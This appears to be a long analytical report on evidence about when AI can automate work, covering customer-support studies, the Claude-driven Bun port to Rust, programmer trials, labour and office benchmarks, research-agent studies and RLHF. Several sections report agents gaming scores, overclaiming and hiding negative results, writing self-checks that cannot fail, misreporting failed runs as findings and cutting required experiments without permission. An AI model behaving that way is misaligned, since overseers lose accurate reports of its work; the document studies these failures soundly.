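Customer support by text chat should suit AI well, because companies record the conversations and know how they ended. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2024) studies an early deployment at a large American software company. Its 5,172 support agents, most of them in the Philippines, answered technical questions from small businesses. The company gave some of them an assistant built on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, mainly in the autumn and winter of 2020–21. During each chat, the assistant suggested replies that the agent could use, edit or ignore.

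The company could train only a few agents at a time, so people on the same team got the tool in different months. The researchers used these differences in timing to estimate the tool's effect. The tool raised the number of problems an agent solved per hour by 15%, from an average of about two. Managers decided who went first, which could have biased the result, but correcting for this made the estimated effect larger. The company had also run a small randomised pilot with about 50 workers. It gave similar results, although the researchers had no records of who was in the control group and had to use all the other agents for comparison.

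Less skilled and less experienced agents gained most, solving about 30% more problems per hour. Agents with two months of experience who used the tool did as well as agents with more than six months who didn't. The most skilled agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their conversations fell a little.

The assistant's makers had trained it on past chats labelled with outcomes, such as whether the agent solved the problem and how long it took. They gave extra weight to chats by the best agents, so the model could pick up habits that those agents had never written down. Chats lasted about 40 minutes, so the outcome of each was known almost immediately. The assistant made no suggestions on topics with too few examples. More data made its suggestions better, but the gains were largest on moderately rare problems, because agents already knew how to deal with the common ones.

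The best agents followed the suggestions more closely over time, even though this made their conversations slightly worse. If they contribute fewer solutions of their own, later versions of the model will have less data to learn from.

The 15% figure comes from GPT-3, now a very old model, but the pattern has held up with newer technology. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a large randomised experiment at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, where an assistant made service faster and raised customer ratings, with little change in how often customers had to try again. The lowest-rated agents again gained the most in ratings. At both companies a person decided what to send to the customer, so neither study tested whether the AI could do the job alone.

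### The Bun port

Programming offers a much better check on AI's work than a customer's reaction does, and a project from May 2026 shows how much AI can do with such a check. Bun, which has over 22 million downloads a month, runs and builds JavaScript software. Jarred Sumner wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory by hand, and memory-management mistakes kept causing crashes and leaks. The compiler for another language, Rust, rejects many of these mistakes before the program can run.

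Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes how he had Anthropic's Claude, mostly a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5, translate all 535,496 lines in 11 days. He estimates that a small team would have needed a year. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. The work went as follows:

1. Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Bun's Zig patterns in Rust, and Claude wrote the results up as a guide. Other copies of Claude worked out how long each piece of data had to stay in memory.
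2. He tried the method on three files. For each file, one copy of Claude translated, two looked for errors and another made the corrections.
3. He then ran it on all 1,448 files, with as many as 64 copies working at once. At their peak they wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, none of which worked yet.
4. Further rounds fixed the compiler's error messages, got individual commands running, and worked through Bun's whole test suite.

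The old program supplied the data, since it contained a working example of everything the new one had to do. The compiler and the tests supplied the feedback. The test suite makes about a million checks, and Bun's developers had written it in TypeScript, not Zig, so it could run unchanged on the new version. The programmer Willison (2026) calls this a crucial factor in the project's success. Sumner also narrowed the search space by asking for a mechanical translation that kept Bun's design, so nobody had to decide what the program should do.

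These checks still let some errors through. In one case, the new code passed a piece of memory to a library that would need it later, then freed it immediately. The code compiled and looked plausible, but the library would have used the freed memory. A reviewing copy of Claude caught the mistake. It had seen only the change, not the reasoning behind it, and had been told to assume the code was wrong.

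Sumner watched the process throughout, but when something went wrong he changed the instructions instead of repairing the code. Early on, copies of Claude disrupted one another's work with version-control commands, so he banned those commands. This is close to the condition in the claim under test, that AI works without a person correcting each answer. By July, Willison had found the names of 563 Rust files inside Claude Code, Anthropic's widely used programming tool, which suggests the new Bun was already running on many computers.

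The port is strong evidence that good data, fast checks and a narrow search space can be enough for AI to complete even a very large task. It is much weaker evidence that AI needs them, because nobody attempted the same job on a comparable program without tests.

### Randomised trials with programmers

Trials with programmers have given mixed results, partly because the tasks differed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which programmers wrote a simple web server in JavaScript. Those with GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that suggests code, finished twice as quickly. The task was a standard exercise with a clear result and many public examples for the AI to learn from.

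Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested AI on something closer to ordinary professional work in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Sixteen experienced programmers brought 246 tasks from large projects they knew well, and the researchers randomly allowed or barred AI on each one. The programmers took 19% longer when AI was allowed. They had expected AI to save them 24% of the time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. Users' reports of how much time AI saves them are therefore poor evidence on their own.

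This slowdown occurred even though the programmers had a compiler and tests. One likely reason is that acceptable code also had to meet the projects' unwritten standards for style, documentation and design, which the tests did not cover.

METR repeated the experiment with newer tools and published the results in February 2026. Programmers from the original group now worked about 18% faster with AI, and new recruits about 4% faster, though both uncertainty ranges included a small slowdown. METR thought the true gain was probably larger. Between 30% and 50% of the participants said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI, and AI probably helped most on those tasks. Randomised trials need participants who are willing to work without AI, and such people become harder to find as the tools improve.

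### Whole projects for a client

Most paid work has no test suite that can check it automatically. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measures how well AI agents do such work on their own, using 240 projects, most of them bought from freelancers who had already done the work for clients. The projects include game development, product design, architecture, video and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. An agent receives the client's brief and files, and three people judge whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the professional's.

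In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, and many failures were crude. Some agents delivered corrupted files, and others produced eight seconds of video when the client asked for eight minutes. Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8% by the middle of 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November, Anthropic's announcement of Claude Fable 5.2 reported a score of 41.3% for the new model, compared with about 21% for Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

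Better models account for only part of this rise. For the mid-2026 tests, the Center for AI Safety gave each agent up to 24 hours, a desktop with more than 30 professional applications, and a budget of $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5. A second agent acted as a critic, opening the finished files and comparing them with the brief. The first agent kept revising until the critic approved the work or the budget ran out. Adding the critic improved the results, as one would expect if a shortage of feedback had limited the agents.

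The failures in 2025 also fit this explanation. Mazeika and colleagues trace many of them to agents that could not check their own work, especially in architecture, games and websites, where someone has to look at the result and try it out. The early successes fit less well, because they included logos, advertisements and sound effects, for which no automatic check of quality exists. Image and audio models have learned from enormous collections of examples, which may have made up for the missing check.

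The size of a project explains little about whether AI models can complete it. The Center for AI Safety found that models were no less successful on projects that had taken professionals longer. Models finished in minutes some digital art and programming that would take a person hours, but they could not reliably transcribe a piece of music. That failure is hard to reconcile with the claim, because transcription appears to meet all the conditions. It has a largely agreed right answer, a standard notation, and plenty of recordings and scores to learn from.

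The score of 41.3% on work that only a person can judge weakens the claim that AI needs an automatic check. But each judge took an average of only 11.4 minutes to assess work that had typically taken a professional more than a day. That is slower than a software test but much faster than a month-long synthesis, so the result leaves open whether AI can manage with a slow check.

Automating the judge has not worked well so far. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until its overall pass rate matched that of human judges on older models. It then accepted 17.9% of projects by GPT-5.5, a newer model, while people accepted 6.25%, so about two-thirds or more of the work it accepted was not good enough. Finding flaws can require the kind of skill that the agents being judged lack. For one project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, made with an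 image generator, and a crude 3D model that did not match it. A judge has to open the 3D file in the right program to notice the mismatch. The AI judge did rank the models in nearly the right order, so it can still help developers compare them.

The human judgements also have limits. The judges agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but they would have agreed about as often if each had rejected 97% of the work at random. Mazeika and colleagues therefore had good reason to audit the work that the judges passed.

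### Office tasks and public tests

Models reached expert level much sooner on GDPval, a benchmark from OpenAI. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (*GDPval*, 2025) based it on the work of professionals in 44 occupations who had an average of 14 years' experience. They found that the best models of 2025 produced work approaching the experts' in quality. According to *How close is AI to taking my job*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, GPT-5.2 then matched the experts, though AI's effects on the economy were still muted.

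GDPval and the Remote Labor Index gave very different results in the same month, even though both relied on human judgement. Mazeika and colleagues attribute the difference to the tasks. GDPval concentrates on activities that many professions share, such as writing, searching the web and administration, while the Remote Labor Index uses complete freelance projects in many file formats. Models have been trained on far more reports than architectural drawings, and they can reread a report much more easily than they can inspect a building in 3D. Models therefore have both more relevant training data and easier ways to check their work on GDPval, and the comparison cannot show how much each advantage contributed to the difference in results.

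A public benchmark can also become a target for training. Mercor, a company that supplies data to AI developers, wrote additional tasks in the style of GDPval and kept them private. Claude Opus 5 scored 85.6% on the public tasks and 62.9% on Mercor's extended version, and Grok 4.6 fell from 86.0% to 61.8%. Fable 5 fell only from 78.6% to 65.3%, which moved it from last place among the five leading models to first. Harder tasks would explain the lower scores, but they less easily explain the change in ranking, which suggests that some models had gained more than others from training on material like the public tasks.

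### Exact marking without exact feedback

Some business benchmarks have an exact automatic check, and models still fail many of their tasks. Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* covers simulated companies with email, customer records and spreadsheets. An agent receives a request of the kind an operations employee might get, and the benchmark scores only the resulting data. The best model on human-resources tasks, GPT-6.2 Astra, scores 43.3%. Artificial Analysis (2026) ran a similar test in July that checked the final state of a company's databases, and the best score was 51%.

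This looks like a direct counterexample to the idea that checkable tasks are easy for AI. But the checks in these benchmarks belong to the examiner. The agent has to act without knowing what the final data should look like, and learns nothing from the mark. In the Bun port, Claude could run the tests, read the errors and try again. The distinction matters for comparing results:

| Work | What decides success | Can the AI use that check as it works? | Result |
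|---|---|---|---|
| Bun port | Compiler and tests | Yes | Finished in 11 days and in use by July 2026 |
| AutomationBench, human resources | Exact check of the resulting data | No | 43.3% |
| Database test by Artificial Analysis | Exact check of the final database | No | 51% (July 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index | Three human judges | No, though a critic agent can stand in | 41.3% (November 2026) |

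The tasks differ too much for the table to prove that access to the check explains the difference in results. It does show that a task can be marked exactly without providing good feedback. An employee filing a change to someone's contract is in the same position as the agent, and may learn of a mistake only when the next payslip is wrong. DeepSeek already trains its models on imitations of business software, so scores on such tests might rise quickly.

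### Judgement, taste and slow results

Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work, which includes designing graphics, analysing data and planning research. It gave six models 11 tasks, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if an employee had submitted it.

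The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that required judgement or picking up a style from examples. Fable 5.1 had many samples of Epoch's graphics but still produced a cluttered chart. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with an output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as a finding about the models it was testing. Epoch had dropped a simpler chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right first time, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing solved tasks keeps the test useful, but the results then understate how well the models do the job as a whole.

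Newer models also fell short. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard for an employee. The two models in the title were among the six, and they lead Epoch's index of general capability. OpenAI had advertised GPT-6.2's "professional outputs that match industry standards". The finding and OpenAI's claim could both be accurate for different work, since an industry's general standard is easier to learn from public examples than one organisation's preferences.

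The claim predicts this weakness, but taste is not always an obstacle. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, the business-school professor Mollick (2026) describes asking Fable 5.2, in one prompt with no corrections, for something impressive to show his readers. It produced a video with a twist ending that he judged to be about as good as a human expert's. A request that many different videos would satisfy is far easier to meet than one for a chart in the house style because, in terms of the search model, the base rate of acceptable answers is higher.

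Other professional work is hard because nobody has stated the whole problem. In one task from Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a benchmark of tax work, a client who moved out of her flat in August 2024 asks whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. An agent correctly told her she could claim a large tax exemption either way, but did not mention that she would lose it if the sale slipped past the end of August 2027. The difficulty was thinking of a question the client had not asked, rather than getting data, because the rule is public and easy to look up. Surge AI, which sells training data, chose this case as an illustration, so it does not show how common such omissions are.

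Feedback is also slow and noisy when running a business. In 2025, in an experiment called Project Vend, Anthropic let Claude Sonnet 3.7 manage a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The shop lost money, partly because the model sold some goods below cost and let customers talk it into discounts. In a second phase later that year, newer models had better records of costs and customers, and had to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. The shop then mostly made a profit. Anthropic improved the models and the feedback at the same time, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed.

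A shop learns the result of a sale within days, but company strategy can take years to judge. The benchmarks offer little evidence on such work because slow results make it hard to mark. The Remote Labor Index leaves out projects that require dealing with a client or working in a team. It also excludes projects whose success becomes clear only after a wait, such as improving a website's position in search results. Its scores therefore largely omit paid work with feedback as slow as that of laboratory science.

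## Tests of AI agents on research tasks

Most tests of research agents involve machine learning or simulated chemistry and physics, because experiments in these fields take minutes or hours. The tests therefore provide little evidence about research that depends on slow laboratory work. But because nearly all of them give fast feedback, they help show what else an agent needs, particularly whether it needs a numerical score to optimize.

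### Projects with a simulator

In *Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery*, Song, Lu and colleagues (2025) compared how well models answer questions about a field with how well they make discoveries in it. Their Scientific Discovery Evaluation has 1,125 questions drawn from research in biology, chemistry, materials science and physics. It also has eight projects in which a model proposes candidates, a simulator or another program scores them, and the model uses the scores to propose better ones.

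In one project, the models searched 1.37 million metal compounds for the one with the highest polarisability, a measure of how easily an electric field shifts a molecule's electrons. GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 all found it within 100 proposals. A hundred random guesses would have had about a one in 14,000 chance of finding it. No model did well on questions about the properties of such compounds, so the simulator's scores apparently made up for much of what the models did not know.

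Planning the synthesis of a molecule gave the opposite result. GPT-5 scored 85% on the questions, but in the project the models often wrote invalid molecules or reactions, and they did no better than older programs designed for the task. A computer can check for such errors quickly, and the older programs could search the possible syntheses, so the failures came from the language models rather than from slow checks or an unsearchable space.

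### One model with a target and without one

In two studies from the summer of 2026, agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 did research on AI. They had a score to raise in one study and an open question to investigate in the other.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, set teams of five agents to work on ten alignment failures, ways in which a model behaves contrary to its developers' wishes. These include deception, obeying instructions hidden in a document, and sycophancy, which here means giving in to a user's mistaken belief. The agents had to retrain small open models to behave better. They worked in a loop:

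1. An agent reads a survey of earlier research and the team's results so far, chooses a training method, and writes a short paper describing it before seeing any result.
2. Another copy of Claude checks the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on the benchmark's own questions.
3. The agent trains the small model for about half an hour on one chip.
4. A separate program scores the trained model on three to five benchmarks and posts the result for the whole team.

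For each benchmark, the program calculates how much the training has narrowed the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score, as a share of that gap. It then takes the geometric mean of these shares, so a method that closes half the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third scores zero, whereas an ordinary average would give 33%. It also disqualifies any method that clearly damages the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

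The agents reduced all ten failures. The improvements carried over to a benchmark the agents had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times larger. For almost every failure, the improvements also appeared in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

For comparison, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers who had published on these failures. The researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and their ideas covered seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers never saw a score and could not revise their ideas, while the agents' best method was the best of about 150 attempts. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and left the model's general abilities intact.

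The comparison may therefore show the value of feedback more than whose ideas were better. Chen and colleagues also started 30 runs from a researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. The two groups ended with similar scores, so the source of the first idea made little difference once agents could test and revise.

The result also depended on people having assembled several different tests of each failure, because the improvement did not generalise when the agents optimised a single benchmark. When a failure is too new or too rare to have a benchmark, the agents have no score to improve. A monitor also detected cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting the same model to try to get a higher score by chance.

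In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the research questions of two unpublished papers. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect that a model is working on data that differs from what it started with. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use, and extra money for computing. The researchers who had written the unpublished papers then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers. They gave one a 2 out of 6 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

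The agents completed all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and proposed hypotheses similar to the authors' own first ideas. But they tested these on small, hand-made datasets and dropped the most ambitious hypotheses within ten hours. Their final papers reported negative results that the experiments were too weak to support. Both agents had spent less than half of their budget for model use.

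The agents could get feedback by sending drafts to AI reviewers, including a copy of the model that saw only the finished paper. This copy never recommended acceptance and named many of the faults that the human experts later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of designing better experiments. The reviews listed serious and minor faults together, and the agents gave them similar weight. In the study by Chen and colleagues, by contrast, every attempt produced a number that an agent could compare with the previous one.

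The contrast between the two studies is only suggestive. Kirgis and colleagues compared their agents' work with months of work by specialists, while Chen and colleagues used ideas that took a day at most. Two papers are also a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the work. But when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, the agent failed in much the same ways.

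### Evidence that agents collect and then ignore

An agent can also fail to use good feedback. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (April 2026), Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues analysed more than 25,000 agent runs in eight scientific domains, using GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. Some tasks call for a known procedure, such as running a molecular simulation. In others, the agent has to work out something hidden. For example, it identifies the ions in a simulated solution by adding reagents and noting colours and precipitates, or infers how a circuit is wired by measuring resistances.

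The best agents scored almost perfectly on the simpler procedures, but none reached 60% on the hardest versions of two tasks, identifying ions and working out a molecule's structure from its spectra. To find out why, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label the steps in a sample of the runs, and its labels agreed closely with those of human experts. In 68% of these runs, the agent obtained a result but didn't use it. In 53%, it stated a hypothesis and never tested it. In only 26%, it revised a belief in response to a contradictory result.

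Ignoring evidence does not by itself explain the failures. Agents ignored evidence more often in procedural tasks (82%) than in tasks that required testing hypotheses (60%), yet they did better on the procedural ones. An agent can get a simulation right by following the steps, regardless of how it interprets the intermediate results, but it can only identify an unknown ion from the results of its tests.

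Ríos-García and colleagues also gave agents part of the record of an earlier successful run. Agents improved on procedural tasks when they received just the first one or two steps, but they improved on tasks that required testing hypotheses only when they received nearly the whole solution.

These agents had quick, cheap and mostly accurate feedback, so the conditions in the claim under test are not enough unless the model can also learn from what it sees. Reasoning ability, which the researchers measured with separate questions, accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in success. The scaffold, the software that connects the model to its tools, accounted for 1.5%. The researchers conclude that developers will have to change how they train models. How much newer models have improved remains an open question, since GPT-4o dates from 2024.

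*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), which covers 100 research tasks, found related mistakes in newer agents. In 78.1% of its analyses, agents overclaimed and concealed negative results, and in 69.0% they took shortcuts or validated their work with a test it could not fail. On the 30 tasks with a target score, agents typically failed by raising the score without doing the work it was meant to measure. A measurable target can therefore do harm without safeguards like those Chen and colleagues used.

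Agents also write poor checks of their own work. In an example from *Into the Unknown* (2026), Claude Fable 5 wrote a program to confirm that all its planned experiments had run, but based it on an incomplete schedule. The program reported 41 out of 41 runs complete while four planned experiments were missing, and the agent kept relying on it in later reviews.

### Which failures newer models still make

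*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) records how models from 2025 failed in attempts to take a machine-learning idea to a finished paper. Trehan and Chopra used Gemini 2.5 Pro to plan and two Claude models to write the code and the text. Three of the four attempts failed. The fourth produced a paper for Agents4Science, a conference that required AI first authors and accepted 48 of 254 valid submissions. This paper reported the negative result that a plausible way of detecting attempts to get round a model's safety rules does not work well.

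Even these attempts had human help. People approved the ideas, stopped most of the failing experiments and toned down the paper's claims.

Many of the early failures were practical. The coding agent kept using an outdated command for a cloud service, although its instructions contained the current one. When a long training run hit a time limit, the agent treated the delay as an error and replaced the planned method with a simpler one, which removed the idea that the experiment was meant to test. Trehan and Chopra group what went wrong into six types. One is insufficient knowledge of the field, and the other five resemble findings from later tests:

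| Failure type in 2025 models | Related finding with later models |
|---|---|
| Falling back on what is common in the training data | 98% of the methods that the agents of Chen and colleagues tried on sycophancy used the same basic technique |
| Drifting from the plan to something easier | Agents in *Into the Unknown* cut required experiments without permission |
| Losing track during long tasks | Agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues ignored rules on page length and on time for exploration |
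| Declaring success despite obvious failure | Overclaiming in 78.1% of analyses in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* |
| Weak taste in designing experiments | Agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues rejected hypotheses after tests on tiny datasets |

Practical failures have become much rarer. Before their experiment, Kirgis and colleagues surveyed collaborators who work on AI, and nine of the eleven who answered the question expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not fix. The agents solved every technical problem except a bug in the software that ran them. A crash makes it obvious that a program has failed, but there is no such signal when an experiment is too small to support its conclusion. Most of the remaining failures also lack a clear signal, as one would expect if progress depended on feedback.

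Keeping a record of past work can help AI agents with research tasks. In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026), five agents found better solutions sooner, on average, when they could carry code, hypotheses and notes from one machine-learning task to related ones. Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept a substantial advantage under stricter controls, so access to a record does not ensure that an agent will use it well.

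### What running the code caught

The largest test of research agents so far appears in *A Society of AI Scientists*, a preprint that Samuel Schmidgall, Rehaan Ahmad and 41 co-authors released on 19 November 2026, according to the newsletter issue *No. 036* (Torres, 2026). *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes the test in detail. For twelve weeks, 936 agents from 35 laboratories posted studies to a shared server, discussed them in chat rooms and reviewed one another's work. People provided the hardware, budgets and research topics, but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. Most experiments used fairly small language models, so agents could check the results by running the code.

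In the final week, one laboratory's agents founded a journal, whose agent referees read only the text of each paper. When a lack of credit interrupted the refereeing, the agent acting as editor looked at the code behind three submissions. Within 15 minutes it had found a serious fault in each:

- One program looked up the answer key.
- One prompt contained the functions that the model was supposed to discover.
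- One script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer.

The editor's warning led another agent to check its own submission, and it found that benchmark answers had leaked into the experiment. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, the result was no longer statistically significant, and the agent withdrew the paper.

The text-only referees did much worse. They caught the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts, but they also raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, because those versions disclosed the limitation. They would therefore have accepted 5 broken drafts and 6 corrected ones. If half of all submissions were broken, only about 55% of the papers these referees accepted would be sound, compared with 50% if every paper were accepted.

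The criticisms that the referees made from reading the papers were still useful as leads. To test 276 of them, a guest editor turned them into scripts and ran the scripts on the papers' data. Of the 156 criticisms that the referees had called major, 77 overturned the paper's main conclusion, as did 24 of the 120 minor ones.

Agents could run the code and still misinterpret the results. Of 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, 68% presented this as proof that no effect existed. Some agents mistook technical faults for discoveries. In one case, they plotted thousands of errors caused by a limit on requests as a "collapse" of self-improvement.

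Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) reports that the AI agents' research was more rigorous than human research. Two Gemini models reached this result by comparing the text of 202 agent papers with matched human preprints. The result deserves caution because all 21 text-only model judges that the project checked failed a simple test involving papers with scrambled words. The agents' overall advantage also came entirely from one laboratory with a structured process for replicating results. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human ones.

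The agents contributed far fewer new ideas than human papers did. The researchers compared 125 studies by AI agents on continual learning (training a model on new material without losing what it learned earlier) with 166 human papers accepted by leading conferences. Of the human papers, 90% introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, metric or problem setting, compared with 20% of the agent studies. A fix that beat the strongest existing method appeared in 76% of the human papers and 11% of the agent studies. Most agents diagnosed a fault in a test they had built and proposed no solution.

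This comparison exaggerates the difference, because conferences select papers partly for novelty and nobody had selected the agents' studies for it. When Gemini judges compared agent papers with ordinary preprints, they rated the human papers only 0.39 points higher for novelty on a ten-point scale. But these ratings are weak evidence, and selection would have to be very strong to explain the whole gap between 20% and 90%.

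In the project's controlled trials, agents that could see one another's scores crowded around an early leader instead of exploring. But Chen and colleagues found that sharing can help. When they removed the forum where agents posted results, the score on sycophancy fell from 23.3% to 17.1%, though they ran each version only once. Both results make sense if shared scores help a group improve a known approach but discourage it from looking for others. Retraining on early successes can have a similar effect in the search model of Avestimehr and colleagues.

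### Who chooses the problem

In all these tests, people supplied the topic or the question. Bisht and colleagues argue that this dependence is built into current systems and that larger models will not remove it. They say that scientists who use AI drift towards problems that have a numerical signal, because AI methods need one. They compare this to the McNamara fallacy, in which an institution measures what is easy to measure, ignores the rest, and ends up believing that the rest does not exist. Scientists might choose quite different problems if they began with a need rather than a powerful tool.

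The researchers argue that more software around the model would not help, because someone has chosen the problem before the agent starts, and a critic agent can only choose among ideas the model has already produced. They think training on more papers would not help either, because the model learns the consensus of a field and becomes less likely to propose anything that contradicts it. They also argue that developers' use of human preferences narrows the range of ideas further, and report that twelve models they tested proposed similar hypotheses.

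Bisht and colleagues use Dan Shechtman's work as their example of an idea against the consensus. In 1982 he saw a crystal pattern with a five-fold symmetry that the accepted theory ruled out, and he later won a Nobel Prize for the discovery. Bisht and colleagues think a statistical model would probably have dismissed the observation. But most of Shechtman's colleagues also rejected it for several years, so the example shows that such independence is rare among people too.

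The opposing view is that models keep overcoming limits that once looked fundamental. Jedlička (2026), in *Quo Vadis?*, points to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions on which leading models often scored below 10% in early 2025 and later passed 40%. Progress has been faster on ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether a system can work out unfamiliar rules. The ARC Prize Foundation reported scores below 1% for leading models in March 2026, and by November it had verified a score of 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra on the standard set-up. Jedlička concludes that the scientist's role can already shrink largely to defining the objective, prompting the system and supervising it.

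Jedlička therefore leaves the choice of objective to people, which is the part of research that Bisht and colleagues say AI cannot yet take over. Rising benchmark scores also don't show whether AI can make that choice, because each benchmark supplies the problems. A better test would let agents choose what to investigate and then measure whether they chose well.

*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) did this on a small scale. Six models each read seven recent papers on language processing and proposed five cheap follow-up experiments per paper, once as a single agent and once as a team. They also predicted the outcomes and ranked the experiments by how worthwhile they seemed. Other agents then tried to run every proposal, including the lowest-ranked, and three models judged the results. Of 415 proposals, 194 were sound, valuable and new, but only 73 of these also went beyond the original paper in a non-obvious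 way. About 5% opened a new direction.

These results give some support to both sides. About three in five proposals from the four larger models were sound, valuable and new, compared with about one in five from the two smaller models, so more capable models seem to choose better experiments. GPT-6.1 Sol made 42 proposals that were non-obvious and went beyond the paper, while GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model from the same company, made 13. But Claude Fable 5.1, one of the larger models, made only 7, so capability alone cannot explain the differences. The judges recommended larger follow-up studies more often for the Claude models' proposals, which suggests that obvious experiments are often good.

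The models were less good at choosing among their own proposals. Their top choice matched the judges' favourite more often than a random pick would have, but Kanke found no evidence that it did better than the experiment they had written down first. A fresh copy of the same model, without the agent's research, predicted the outcomes about as well as the agent did. However, all the judges were models, and in another test, TASTE, models matched experts' preferences between research proposals little better than chance. Kanke also did not compare the models' proposals with any from human researchers.

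Other results suggest that agents can choose how to approach a given problem. Chen and colleagues' agents did as well without a researcher's idea as with one. In *Autonomous Mathematical Discovery in an Open-World Multi-Agent Environment* (Wesley, 2026), agents chose their own lines of research on a set of mathematical problems and obtained new results on five. Bisht and colleagues are right that people still set the larger agenda. Kanke cites a 2026 assessment by METR that found no evidence that any of four leading AI companies relied on agents to set it. But Bisht and colleagues' prediction that scale will not change this remains untested, and the differences between larger and smaller models in Kanke's experiment count somewhat against it.

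A test of larger choices would be much harder to run. Kanke could check the low-ranked proposals as well as the high-ranked ones because each experiment was limited to 45 minutes on one machine. Testing all 415 proposals would hardly have been practical if each had needed a month-long synthesis.

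## Experiments on human feedback as a training signal for research

Chen and colleagues' agents got a new numerical result to compare after every attempt, while Kirgis and colleagues' agents got mostly written criticism and did much worse. Few scientific ideas come with a number at first. Chatbots once posed the same problem, since no program can compute whether a reply is helpful. Developers instead used people's judgements of replies to train the models. This method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), turned models that continued a text into models that answer questions. Scientists' judgements of hypotheses might similarly be used to train models for research.

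### How comparisons become a score

People find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to give consistent marks, so RLHF usually starts from comparisons. The standard pairwise preference model, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, assumes that every answer has a hidden score *r*, and that a rater's choice between answers A and B depends only on the difference between their scores:

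P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If the scores are equal, the rater is equally likely to choose either one. The chance of choosing A is 73% if A leads by 1 point and 88% if it leads by 2.

The reward model is a language model that someone has altered to produce a score instead of text. Its training minimises the average, over all the comparisons, of this loss:

loss = −log P(rater prefers the answer that the rater did in fact prefer)

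The loss is 0.13 when the reward model scores the preferred answer 2 points above the other and 2.13 when it scores it 2 points below, so confident mistakes raise the loss most.

Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to make the following quantity as large as possible, on average over its answers:

r(answer) − β × log(π(answer) / π₀(answer))

Here π is the probability that the current model gives the answer, and π₀ is the probability that the starting model gives it. The second term penalizes drift from the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty matters because the reward model learned from answers like the starting model's, and its scores become less reliable for very different answers.

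In the best possible solution, each answer's new probability is proportional to π₀ × e^(r/β). This is also the formula for anchored retraining in the search model of Avestimehr and colleagues, and it has the same limit, because an answer that the starting model never gives keeps a probability of zero. RLHF therefore shifts a model towards those answers, among the ones it could already produce, that the raters were able to recognise as better.

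Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) works well for everyday requests. In *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) found that raters preferred the answers of a small model trained with RLHF to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. Their raters agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so RLHF can evidently work even when raters often disagree.

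### What a rater can judge on sight

A rater comparing two emails to a customer who wants a refund can pick the better one in a minute or so, without further evidence. The rater checks whether each email answers the question, states the policy correctly and sounds polite, and nearly all the information needed is in the emails or already known to the rater.

Suppose the rater is a chemist, and the two texts propose different coatings to stop a battery electrolyte from reacting with moisture. The chemist can judge whether each proposal is clear, whether it contradicts known facts, and perhaps whether a laboratory could test it within a year. But the main question is whether the coating works, and the chemist cannot answer that from the text.

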